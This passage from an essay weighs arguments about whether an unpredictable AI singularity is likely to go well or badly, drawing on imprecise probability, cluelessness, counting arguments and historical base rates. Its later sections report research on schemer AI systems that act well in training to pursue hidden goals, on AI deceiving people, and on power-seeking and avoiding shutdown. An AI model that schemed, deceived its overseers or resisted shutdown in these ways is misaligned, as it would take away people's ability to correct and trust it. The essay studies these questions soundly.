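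The most famous example comes from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. He imagined an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and a chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) drawn at random. He asked how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

- If you fix one end of the chord and choose its direction at random, the probability is 1/3.
- If you fix its direction and choose its distance from the centre at random, the probability is 1/2.
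- If you choose its midpoint at random from the area inside the circle, the probability is 1/4.

Bertrand concluded that the three answers are neither right nor wrong, because the question is badly posed. "At random" has no definite meaning until someone says how to choose the chord. A physicist could build a machine that draws chords in one of these ways and measure how often they are long. But nobody can run a series of singularities to find out which description of the possible outcomes gives the right frequencies.

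### A range instead of a number

Another response to ignorance is to use a set of probabilities instead of a single one. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, by Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, describes a game with an oddly shaped object that has sides marked A and B and moves in a way the players don't understand. On the standard Bayesian view, a player's confidence that the object will land on A can be modelled as a precise probability. With *imprecise probabilities*, it can be modelled as a set, such as all probabilities from 5% to 95%.

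A person who uses such a set can assert something only if it holds for every probability in the set. If the range for a very good outcome is 5% to 95%, they can say that the outcome is at least 5% likely and that it isn't certain. They can't say whether it is more or less likely than not, because the range includes probabilities on both sides of 50%. They could say "probably very good" only if the whole range were above 50%, which would require evidence against all the lower figures.

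Anthony DiGiovanni (2026) argues that averaging the range to get back to 50% requires weights for the different values, and that people use a range precisely because they have no non-arbitrary way to choose those weights. DiGiovanni was replying to a commenter who had suggested something similar on *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni's post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Even a range of 5% to 95% is narrower than total ignorance would justify. Suppose someone with that range finds evidence that is ten times as likely if a very good outcome lies ahead as it is otherwise. By Bayes' theorem, the range becomes about 34% to 99.5%. But the same evidence would not change a range that contained every value between 0% and 100%, because as each value rose, a smaller one would rise to replace it. A Starting value of about 0.1% would rise to 1%, for example. Someone who begins by ruling out no probability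 therefore can't learn much from evidence of this kind.

Some philosophers think that degrees of belief should be precise. Adam Elga argued for this in 2010 with a pair of bets, adapted here to the singularity. The first bet loses \$10 if the outcome is very good and wins \$15 if it isn't. The second wins \$15 if the outcome is very good and loses \$10 if it isn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain \$5. But a person whose probability for a very good outcome ranges from 5% to 95% could turn down the first bet and then the second, because each looks bad at one end of the range. Elga thinks it is irrational to turn down both.

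If he is right, people should assign a single probability to a very good outcome, but the bets don't determine which one. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% will take the first bet and someone who thinks it is 90% will take the second, so both avoid the mistake.

### Is any probability warranted?

People who doubt that the singularity's outcome can be given a probability often cite the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for cases in which people know how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which they don't know this, usually because the situation is "in a high degree unique" and can't be grouped with similar ones. The first arrival of superintelligence would be a clear example of uncertainty. Knight also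 noticed that people ordinarily speak of the "risk" of a loss but the "uncertainty" of a gain. This habit may make "radical uncertainty" sound more hopeful than it should.

Knight allowed for estimates even when uncertainty can't be measured. He thought that opinion, not scientific knowledge, guides most of what people do. When people face a single isolated case, he wrote, they express their opinion as so many successes in so many trials and treat it like any other probability. In such a case, whether anyone can measure the uncertainty makes no practical difference. He thought sensible people almost never consider a case completely isolated unless their whole fortune or their life is at stake. A singularity that could kill everyone fits this exception, so calling it uncertain in Knight's sense is no reason to ignore the danger.

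Others have thought that complete ignorance doesn't justify any probability. The nineteenth-century logician George Boole proposed representing it by 0/0, which has no definite value, rather than 1/2. Norton reaches a related view by separating two ideas in the principle of indifference. He regards it as a truism that you shouldn't prefer one possibility to another without a reason. But he thinks the paradoxes show that probabilities can't always represent the resulting state of mind.

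In Norton's alternative, a completely ignorant person gives the same degree of support, $I$, to every claim that logic alone doesn't settle. A very good outcome gets exactly as much support as its denial. "Very good", "middling", and "very good or middling" also all get $I$. If these were probabilities, the third would be the sum of the first two, so $I = I + I$ and $I$ would have to be zero. But then "very good" and "not very good" would both have a probability of zero, although one of them must be true. Norton therefore gives up the addition rule for complete ignorance.

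In *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objects that Knightian uncertainty is never rational. The commenter argues that even if you can only put very wide limits on a probability, your average estimate will surely differ from one problem to another. This is reasonable for people who know something about AI, but their estimates differ because of what they know about each problem.

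### Cluelessness about consequences

Philosophers have met a similar difficulty with ordinary actions. In 2000, James Lenman used it to argue against consequentialism, the moral theory that only an act's consequences determine whether it is right. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) sets out his reasoning. Many actions, including apparently trivial ones, affect which people will exist later. Their actions affect who exists after them, and so on, in ways that nobody can trace. People can therefore foresee only a tiny part of the total consequences.

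Greaves describes how this happens when someone stops to help an old woman across a road. Both of them then reach every later point on their journeys at a different time and slightly delay other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds' difference almost certainly means a different child. One might hope that the good and bad effects cancel out. According to Greaves, Cowen accepted this answer in 2006, at least for "big" actions.

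She rejects it for mathematical reasons. If each effect randomly makes the world one unit better or worse, the total usually ends up some way from zero. The typical distance grows with the square root of the number of effects, from about 8 units after 100 effects to about 80 after 10,000.

Greaves thinks that the *expected* difference between helping and not helping does cancel. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness*, and thinks that a restricted principle of indifference applies to it. She admits that nobody knows exactly what the restriction is. But giving up the principle entirely would cause problems, because researchers who interpret medical trials usually start from a prior that treats the possibilities evenly. Mason (2004),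 in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, had similarly argued that people can't defend the principle independently but need it to reason about what to do. The forum post *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, which borrows Lenman's title, also holds that large hidden consequences don't undermine ordinary judgements about expected value.

If these replies are right, effects that nobody can foresee add nothing to the case for or against an action. For AI, Cowen could then count only the benefits he can foresee, such as help with other existential risks.

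Greaves thinks cases of *complex cluelessness* are harder. In these cases, people have some reasons to think that one action's unforeseeable effects would tend to be better, different reasons to think that the alternative's would, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, distributing mosquito nets prevents children from dying of malaria. It also changes the size of the population, perhaps for generations, and there are serious arguments on both sides about whether that is good. Unlike the stories about the dictator, these arguments aren't mirror images of each other. Greaves says that "no remotely plausible epistemic principle" requires people to give equal probabilities to a claim and its denial whenever the arguments are inconclusive.

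Her distinction between simple and complex cluelessness applies to choices between actions, so the closest question about the singularity is whether bringing it about would turn out better than not doing so. Some of its effects involve simple cluelessness. If a company starts training a model on Tuesday instead of Wednesday, different people will be born, and nobody has any reason to expect one group to be better than the other. The choice of whether to build a superintelligence involves complex cluelessness. A superintelligence might cure diseases that people can't, or it might pursue aims that people wouldn't survive. These possibilities give different kinds of reasons for and against building it, and experts have no agreed way of weighing them. So neither the 50% rule nor the hope that everything cancels out applies to this choice.

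*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a later discussion note, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. If so, even the stories about the dictator may not justify equal probabilities.

### The dispute in 2026

DiGiovanni concludes, more radically, that concern for the total good gives no reason to prefer any action to any other, although honesty and compassion may still give reasons. He argues that to prefer one action for the good of everyone, you must expect that an idealised version of yourself, with much better powers of reasoning, would find its total consequences better. He thinks everyone's understanding of the consequences is too coarse to support such an expectation, mainly because many possible consequences have never occurred to anyone.

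DiGiovanni's post replies to many objections. The philosopher William MacAskill and Nate Soares have each argued that the consequences nobody has thought of should cancel out in expectation. DiGiovanni replies that discovering one such consequence ought to change what you believe about the rest, so there is no reason to expect an exact balance. Ngo objects that people also miss possible consequences in everyday decisions, and presumably aren't clueless about those. DiGiovanni answers that people understand the mechanisms in everyday cases much better, so their choices don't depend on what they assume about the consequences they miss.

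Ngo's objection has some force, because everyday decisions and the far future seem to differ only in degree. But then a forecaster has to show that people understand the singularity well enough to forecast it. DiGiovanni suggests investigating this by comparing forecasting methods across fields where important new considerations have turned up more or less often, to see which methods still work when such discoveries are common. Those methods would be the best candidates for forecasts about a civilisation with superintelligence.

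In August 2026 the forum held a competition for criticisms of cluelessness, which attracted 76 essays. According to *Results Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (2026), the judges awarded several prizes but withheld one worth up to \$50,000, and the essays did not significantly change their minds. This is weak evidence that cluelessness is correct, because the three judges included DiGiovanni and his co-author Jesse Clifton. Their paper with Sylvester Kollin and Nicolas Macé, *Bracketing Cluelessness*, explores the idea that people should set aside the consequences they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. Someone who did this with the singularity's long-run effects would not forecast whether they will be good or bad.

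### "Very good" is more than "not catastrophic"

The hundred-scenario count gives extinction only 1%, which might seem to leave 99% for the optimist. But the other 99 scenarios could include worlds in which people live under a permanent dictatorship, or live comfortably with no say in what happens to them, or carry on much as they do now. The probability of a very good outcome is

$$P(\text{very good}) = P(\text{no catastrophe}) \times P(\text{very good} \mid \text{no catastrophe}).$$

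The probability of a very good outcome depends heavily on how likely such an outcome is if humanity avoids catastrophe. Alexander gives about a 66% chance that humanity gets "through okay", but okay may be a long way from very good. If half of those futures were very good, the probability of a very good outcome would be 33%. Even with a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, it would be just under 50%. To reach 90%, someone who is 99% sure that there will be no catastrophe must also believe that, without one, the chance of a very good outcome is about 91%.

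Evidence that makes a catastrophe less likely can also make a very good outcome less likely. Suppose someone assigns a probability of one third each to very good, middling and very bad outcomes, then learns that governments will tightly control every powerful AI system and allow only a few cautious uses. They might reasonably change their estimates to 25%, 65% and 10%.

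## Does unpredictability point to a bad outcome instead?

Some pessimists reason that since nobody can forecast what follows a singularity, it will probably be terrible. Like the hopeful inference, this one needs another premise. Pessimists usually add that only a tiny fraction of possible futures are good. If nobody can tell which future will happen, a good one then seems very unlikely.

### Why good outcomes can look rare

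The broadest version of the claim is about arrangements of matter. Most ways of arranging the atoms of a house don't make a house. Almost no arrangement of the solar system's atoms contains a living person, and even fewer contain a happy one.

Another version comes from *Value is Fragile* (2009), where Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless goals inherited in detail from human morality shape it. He imagines that a mind with nearly all human values except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might want the feelings people enjoy but not care whether they correspond to anything, so it would feel that it had helped a friend without having a friend to help. He writes that losing a single part of human values could destroy all value, though not every such loss would.

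Yudkowsky does not infer a bad outcome from the future being unpredictable. He pictures a galaxy of strange beings trading unimaginable goods if things go *right*. If they go wrong, he expects a dull universe, perhaps one full of paperclips, which nobody who accepted strong unpredictability could forecast.

Fragility matters less the more reliably human values reach whatever ends up in control. Suppose a good future needs 100 separate values to survive the transition. If each has an independent 99.9% chance, all of them survive about 90% of the time. At 99% each, they all survive 37% of the time, and at 90% each, about 0.003%. But the chances may not be independent. A system that learns from millions of books that people value friendship will probably also learn that they dislike boredom. If the values either all survive or all fail, a 90% chance for each means a 90% chance of a good future.

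*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, develops a more careful version of the idea. It treats the value of the future as a product of many factors. If nine of ten factors score 1 and the other scores 0.1, the average is 91% but the product is only 10%. The essay argues that even a world of a hundred billion happy, free and peaceful people on a restored Earth could lose most of its potential value. For example, it might treat digital minds badly, or stay small when a civilisation spanning the galaxy could contain billions of times as much flourishing.

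Forethought calls a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly reach. A future could fall far short of that standard and still be wonderful for everyone living in it. The essay therefore gives a reason to doubt that the future will be nearly as good as possible, but little reason to expect a disaster.

The version that matters most in debates about AI concerns goals and starts from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The possible goals are extremely varied, and most have nothing to do with human welfare. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges quotes a warning that a superintelligence with a "randomly generated utility function" would do nothing with the galaxy that people regard as worthwhile.

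### Rare does not mean unlikely

All these versions leave out the process that picks the outcome. Let $f$ be the fraction of possible outcomes that are good. Let $s$ be the number of times likelier the process is to produce any given good outcome than any given bad one. Then

$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{s f}{s f + (1 - f)}.$$

Suppose one possible outcome in a million is good, and let $s$ be how many times more likely the process is to produce a given good outcome than a given bad one. If $s = 1$, the chance of a good outcome is one in a million. If $s$ is a million, the chance is 50%, and if $s$ is a hundred million, it is 99%. Concluding that a good outcome is unlikely just because few outcomes are good assumes that $s$ is close to 1. Unpredictability doesn't support that assumption, because if we don't know how strongly the process favours good outcomes, we can't conclude that it barely favours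 them.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives two examples of processes that hit tiny targets. Very few ways of shaping metal make an aircraft, but engineers build aircraft all the time. Very few genomes produce working wings, but natural selection has produced them more than once. (Natural selection has also produced parasites, so a process that can hit a small target won't necessarily hit the one people want.)

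Such considerations led William MacAskill to revise his estimate of how good the future will be if humanity survives. In *What We Owe the Future*, he had put its expected value at less than 1% of what it could be. He later moved close to 10%, then settled on 5–10%, so he still expects humanity to miss most of what it could achieve.

### When surprises are mostly bad

A pessimist can also argue that surprises tend to be harmful. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* (Langosco, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of situation. In a *default-success* situation, disaster requires several things to go wrong together. In modern aviation, for example, a crash might take bad weather, a misunderstanding on the radio and a pilot who doesn't follow the checklist. In a *default-failure* situation, any one of several problems is enough to cause failure. For example, when a programmer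 writes an unfamiliar kind of program, it usually crashes, and fixing the first bug exposes a second.

Langosco thinks people normally fail by default when they attempt something for the first time, or when a competent adversary is trying to break what they have built. He thinks both conditions apply to AGI.

Langosco had watched several arguments in which one person gave a high probability of doom and another replied that people are bad at predicting new technology, so the figure should be lower. The two figures were about 10% and 0.5% in one argument, and 90% and 10% in another. He argues that the real disagreement is about whether AI is a default-success or a default-failure situation, not about how uncertain the future is.

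To show why uncertainty might not be reassuring, he imagines someone in charge of a company's software security who believes the system is almost certainly insecure. A colleague points out that this person doesn't fully understand the system and could be wrong. The colleague is right, but attackers get in through the parts of a system that its security engineer misunderstands.

The example depends on attackers. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and their ignorance did patients little harm. Whether a superintelligence would behave like an attacker depends on its aims, so the comparison assumes part of what a pessimist has to prove. The point about first attempts doesn't require an attacker. But programmers can usually fix a failed program and run it again, so a pessimist must also argue that people would get no second chance with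 superintelligence.

Langosco sketches how a careful pessimist might allow for being wrong. The numbers are illustrative and not his own, though he doesn't think they are crazy:

1. Almost every detailed scenario the pessimist can imagine ends in human extinction. The exceptions, such as a sudden treaty that successfully bans large training runs, seem fanciful. Within this model of the future, the probability of doom is 99%.
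2. The model is almost certainly wrong. But most technical surprises would make things worse, because researchers who misunderstand the first AGI are unlikely to have made it safe.
3. Some surprises would help. Safety research might go faster than expected, or governments might delay AGI by about ten years.
4. None of these hopeful stories is likely, but together they have a probability of about 10%.
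5. The overall probability of doom is therefore about 90%.

The 90% estimate depends mostly on how likely doom would be if the model were wrong. Someone who gives the model a 10% chance of being right still reaches 90% if they think doom is 89% likely if the model is wrong, but only about 12% if they think it is 2% likely. Langosco is right that uncertainty need not lower a high estimate of doom, but someone who gives up the model needs separate evidence to stay that pessimistic.

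He also suggests that people should be uncertain about specific things. Not knowing what the first AI to surpass human scientists will be like makes him more pessimistic, because a safety plan that relies on particular assumptions about it will probably fail. Not knowing whether governments will restrict large training runs makes him more optimistic, because he would otherwise expect them to do nothing.

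His example of a justified forecast of disaster is Covid. In February 2020, some people were about 90% confident that the virus would be a disaster, and they were right even though they got many details wrong. But they knew a good deal about how infections spread. Their success shows that people can forecast a disaster in a new situation when they understand the process behind it, not that the newness of a situation is itself a reason to expect disaster.

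### Four steps to doom

Under Langosco's essay, a commenter called titotal defended the people who use uncertainty to argue against doom. In titotal's account, doom requires four things to happen in turn:

1. People develop highly intelligent AI systems.
2. At least one of these systems rebels.
3. It defeats humanity.
4. It then kills or enslaves everyone.

To be 90% confident of doom, a person must be about 97% confident, on average, in each of the four steps, since $0.974^4 \approx 0.90$. titotal thought that pessimists had nowhere near enough evidence for that level of confidence.

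Langosco first answered that the calculation works only if the steps are independent, which they aren't. titotal replied that each figure was a conditional probability, the chance of a step given that the earlier ones had happened. For example, an athlete might have a 95% chance of finishing the swim in a triathlon, a 96% chance of then finishing the cycling, and a 99% chance of then finishing the run. The chance of completing the race is $0.95 \times 0.96 \times 0.99 \approx 0.90$, even though the parts aren't independent, since a fit athlete is likelier to finish every one.

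Langosco accepted this, but thought some of the conditional probabilities were high. He was fairly certain that people would lose if a system far more capable than humanity rebelled. He was least sure that anyone would build such a system within about thirty years. titotal thought nearly the reverse, that the first step was the most likely and an AI victory was "vastly unlikely", at least in the near future.

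The calculation is correct, but if the question is what happens *after* a singularity, the first step has already happened, and a pessimist needs only about 96.5% confidence in each of the other three. Stopping before the last step might not be a good outcome either, because people could lose control of the future without anyone killing or enslaving them.

The same arithmetic applies to optimists. Suppose a very good outcome requires researchers to learn how to control superintelligence, every developer to use what they learn, and the people in charge to use their power well. An optimist who is 90% sure of each step, given the ones before it, should be only 73% sure of the outcome. Dividing a prediction into steps shows how confident someone needs to be in each step, but not which prediction is right.

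### Counting an AI's possible goals

The most detailed dispute about counting concerns *schemers*, AI systems that behave well during training so that they can pursue other goals later. In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the argument that training might produce them. A system that honestly wants to do what its trainers reward must have a fairly specific goal, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well for now would help it achieve that goal later. So among the systems that do well in training, there are "more" possible schemers than non-schemers.

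In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about ordinary neural networks. A network *overfits* if it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. There are far more ways to overfit than to learn the intended rule, so by this reasoning, training should nearly always produce overfit networks.

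Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about $10^{430{,}100{,}828}$ ways to assign an answer to every pair. The network trained on 992 problems. About $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ of the possible assignments get all 992 right, and nearly all of those get most other problems wrong. Yet real networks learn to add numbers that weren't in their training data.

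The bad possibilities are within reach. Belrose and Pope describe experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fail on new examples. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but did no better than chance on other data, and their internal settings were often close to those of networks that worked well. Ordinary training instead produced a network that got 98.5% of new examples right.

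Belrose and Pope conclude that counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference by treating every possible network as equally likely. They also object to treating an AI's goal as a separate slot that could hold anything. They think goals are mostly a way of describing patterns in behaviour, which training shapes directly. They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

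Criticising the counting argument isn't enough to support that figure, because weakening a reason to expect schemers isn't evidence that they are unlikely. Belrose and Pope do offer some evidence that they are. For example, neural networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, but a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically on noticing a small sign that it could escape.

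Carlsmith answered with an analogy. Bob ate at a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. With no other information, it seems sensible to think he probably ate Chinese food. Suppose you then learn that Bob played golf last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting would have misled you about his leisure, but that tells you little about what he eats. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks the success of neural networks shows that counting can mislead, but not that training disfavours schemers.

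Carlsmith had never relied on the strict version of the argument. In the "hazy" version he prefers, he argues only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone has a reason to think training avoids it. He also agreed that direct evidence about what training favours would matter much more than any count. If you learned that Bob loves Mexican food and hates Chinese food, for example, the number of each kind of restaurant would hardly matter in predicting where he'll eat. This makes Carlsmith's position hard to refute, but it also means we can conclude very little from the count.

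### What to count

Other critics, including the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted sets of weights instead of behaviours. A network's *weights* are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. Simple behaviour tends to need fewer fixed weights, so more sets of weights produce it.

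A toy example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 100 switches control a machine. One behaviour requires 20 of them to be in particular positions, so the other 80 can be in any position and $2^{80}$ settings produce it. Another behaviour requires 60 switches to be in particular positions, so only $2^{40}$ settings produce it. A random setting would be about a trillion times likelier to produce the simpler behaviour, even though a list of behaviours would include each one once.

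Later experiments support this picture. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured how much a trained network's weights can vary without changing what it does. The weights had less room to vary in networks that did badly on new data. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits and small photographs, with some wrongly labelled examples added. Even when these came to only about 3% of the original training data, the resulting networks occupied a noticeably smaller region of possible weights. Training may therefore avoid bad networks partly because fewer settings of the weights produce them.

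This answers the objection that counting wrongly predicts overfitting, but it also means that a pessimist now has to show that networks with bad goals take up more room than networks with good ones. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thinks they do, because "pursue some goal or other" is a simpler specification than "pursue helpfulness" and leaves the goal to chance. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) similarly argues that training's preference for simple solutions could lead to a simple but dangerous one even when the data specify good behaviour exactly. An optimist can reply, and Byrnes accepts, that a schemer needs extra computation to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling.

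In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) shows that the problem also affects mathematical results about AI. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a precise sense, most possible goals favour keeping options open. They concluded that most goals favour avoiding being switched off, since that leaves an agent with no options.

Suppose an agent can end up in any of six active states or be switched off, which counts as one state. If we assign values to these seven states at random, being switched off is best only one time in seven. Thorstad imagines replacing the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large set of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 94 states, the best of the 100 states is in Dreamland 94% of the time.

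If counting states is a good guide to what real agents will do, designers could make an AI safe by offering it Dreamland. But the number of states is not a good guide if a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting as much the same. So the theorem can be correct and still not be a guide to what a real AI will want. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but offers no argument that the goals of actual AI systems will be close to random.

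*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a LessWrong post, argues that counting possibilities means little unless we specify how one gets selected. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps hardly any would give it legs, yet natural selection has made legs common among such animals. The author thinks nobody knows how hard it would be to make "don't kill us" equally common among superintelligences, and distrusts both confident optimists and confident pessimists.

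One commenter defended counting with deliberately made-up numbers. The chance that a randomly chosen superintelligent network would be friendly might be one in $10^{9999}$, but training on human text could raise it to about 20%, and further training to about 50%. In this example, though, the final figure depends almost entirely on training rather than on the count.

### What training selects for

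Unpredictability alone therefore supports neither pessimists nor optimists. Pessimists have to show that the process that creates superintelligence selects badly or hardly selects at all, and optimists have to show that it selects well. For AI, most of the evidence about this comes from experience with training.

Pessimists can point to ways training already goes wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that developers cannot fully predict or control how a model will behave, and describes two common problems. In *goal misspecification*, the reward measures something slightly different from what people want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system learns the wrong lesson from its examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a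 video game coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

The coin experiment also gives optimists some evidence. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that putting the coin in random places in just a couple of percent of the training games fixed the problem. The agent learned to go after the coin rather than follow some bizarre rule that also fit those games. Byrnes replied that this kind of success is weaker evidence about a system clever enough to scheme. Such a system would have a reason to behave well in training under almost any goal, so its good behaviour wouldn't show which goal it had.

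Optimists also argue that AI goals are far from random because people choose the training data and targets. Gyges compares pessimists to creationists who calculate the odds of a protein forming by chance and ignore natural selection. Developers train models mainly on human writing and usually build each one by modifying methods that worked before. *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, criticizes the book for supporting its prediction of alien preferences with an analogy to evolution instead of a testable theory. But a system could learn about human values from text without adopting them, and it could use that knowledge to deceive people.

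Thorstad adds that a system's goals can be slightly wrong without being dangerous. An AI that valued green tea a little too highly would be misaligned, but it would have no reason to destroy humanity to get more tea if it also cared about people. Yudkowsky's example of a mind that cannot get bored is different because that mind lacks one value completely and pursues the rest without limit. Pessimists therefore need evidence of large errors, or a reason to think that very powerful systems would turn small errors into large ones.

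Thorstad argues that modern systems are less likely to make such errors, and as evidence he reports asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise an obviously terrible plan, but an answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what a much more capable system would do with real power.

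*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, treats an AI with harmful long-term goals as its greatest concern. It rates the chance that training produces such goals through misgeneralisation as "very unlikely to plausible", depending on which solutions training favours and where people use the system.

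## Have past changes that nobody foresaw turned out well?

Companies have trained AI models for only a few years, but people have lived with the unforeseen effects of inventions throughout history. Cowen relied on this longer record when he cited fire, printing and fossil fuels on Marginal Revolution. The premise that unforeseen changes usually turn out well depends on what that record contains.

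Noah Smith, an economist and blogger, makes a similar appeal to agriculture in *My thoughts on AI safety* (2025). He says the effects of superintelligence seem unknowable at first sight, and compares asking about them to ants five million years ago asking what humans would do to their anthills. He accepts that a superintelligence might kill everyone, but he thinks a species too afraid of extinction to invent anything is probably using its time badly. He asks readers to imagine people so frightened of farming that they stayed hunter-gatherers forever.

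### The argument at its best

A few famous inventions are a weak sample, because anyone can pick the ones that went well. Optimists have a stronger argument if they count every change since 1800, including the bad ones. People then foresaw very little of the next two centuries, and today's world is the combined result of all those changes. Life expectancy at birth was about 30 years around 1800 and is about 73 now. The share of children who die before age five has fallen from roughly 40% to about 4%. Economic historians estimate that around three quarters of the world's people lived in extreme poverty in 1820, compared with about a tenth today.

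Some of these changes also caused enormous harm. Printing helped religious reformers spread their ideas faster than the authorities could suppress them, and the wars of religion that followed killed millions of people. Burning fossil fuels has warmed the planet by about 1.4°C so far. From the 1920s oil companies added lead to petrol to make engines run more smoothly, and the fumes harmed children's brains. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. Even so, few people would choose to live as a random person in 1800 rather than a random person today.

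But the premise is about changes that nobody foresaw, and people brought about some of the largest gains on purpose. Edward Jenner, who introduced vaccination against smallpox, predicted in 1801 that it would wipe out the disease, and in 1980 the World Health Organization announced that it had. Some of the harms weren't complete surprises either. Doctors warned about leaded petrol in 1925, two years after it went on sale, and in 1896 the chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how much the Earth would warm if the air held more carbon dioxide. Gains that people aimed at are evidence that effort works, but they don't show that unforeseen changes are safe.

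The answer also depends on when someone asks. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, and skeletons from many regions suggest that early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the hunter-gatherers before them. Someone judging agriculture after its first few thousand years might well have called it a mistake. In England, life expectancy showed no lasting rise in the three centuries after Gutenberg began printing. Some results that look good now may look worse later. Smith suggests that literacy and low child mortality may already have condemned humanity to "dwindle comfortably into nothingness", presumably because people now have fewer children.

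### Which past cases count

A *reference class* is the set of past cases used to estimate a base rate for a new case. Alexander showed in his Astral Codex Ten reply to Cowen that the base rate depends heavily on which reference class one chooses. Perhaps a hundred major inventions have appeared since agriculture and none of them killed humanity, which suggests a base rate of extinction of about 0%. But Alexander also says that a more intelligent species has followed a less intelligent one about a dozen times in human evolution and wiped it out every time, which suggests a rate of about 100%.

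Neither sample is large enough to justify such an extreme figure. Under a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed, if something has happened $s$ times in $n$ trials, the probability that it happens next time is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

No extinctions in a hundred inventions gives $1/102$, or about 1%, and twelve in twelve successions gives $13/14$, or about 93%. Suppose someone thinks AI is nine times as likely to behave like an invention as like a successor species. Their estimate is then $0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 93\%$, or about 10%, and nearly all of it comes from the comparison they consider unlikely. (Laplace's rule treats every possible underlying rate as equally likely at the start, so it has the usual weaknesses of the principle of indifference.)

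The fossils are evidence against Alexander's sequence, in which *Australopithecus* gave way to *Homo habilis* and *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Finds from Kenya show that *habilis* and *erectus* lived in the same region for nearly half a million years, and researchers disagree on whether one descended from the other. *Paranthropus*, a group of small-brained relatives, lived alongside early humans for more than a million years. Nobody knows how far competition with humans, rather than changes in climate or food, explains why these species died out, and none of them created its successor.

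Neanderthals are the best-documented case. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into Europe. Researchers have proposed several causes, including competition, climate, disease and the fragility of small, scattered populations, and more than one may have contributed. Neanderthal brains were about as large as ours, so it isn't clear that a more intelligent species replaced a less intelligent one. Neanderthals and modern humans also interbred, and most people whose ancestors come from outside Africa get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals.

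"Wiped out" is therefore too strong for most of Alexander's dozen cases. But every human species except ours has disappeared, which is still a worrying record for anyone about to share the planet with a more capable kind of mind.

Alexander says that people on the LessWrong forum call this kind of dispute "reference class tennis" and refuse to play. An alternative is to ask why each set of cases went as it did. A printing press has no aims, and people who dislike what it does can stop using it. Two human species living in one valley needed the same food, and neither controlled the other. A base rate can't settle whether a superintelligence would be more like a printing press or a rival species, because that depends on its aims and on how much control people keep.

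### Records that only survivors keep

If an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it. If a hundred civilisations had developed some dangerous technology and ninety had died of it, historians in the other ten would all report that no invention had destroyed their civilisation.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this effect makes people underestimate the risk of extinction. They are mainly concerned with natural hazards, such as asteroids and huge volcanic eruptions, but the argument is easy to extend to inventions. In their simplest model, a catastrophe has a probability $P$ of happening in some period, and humanity has a probability $Q$ of surviving it. Among the possible histories that still contain people at the end, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

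$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}.$$

If $P$ is 50% and $Q$ is 10%, this comes to about 9%. So survivors who estimated the danger from their own past would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as $Q$ approaches zero. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that people should draw no confidence from history about events that would certainly kill everyone.

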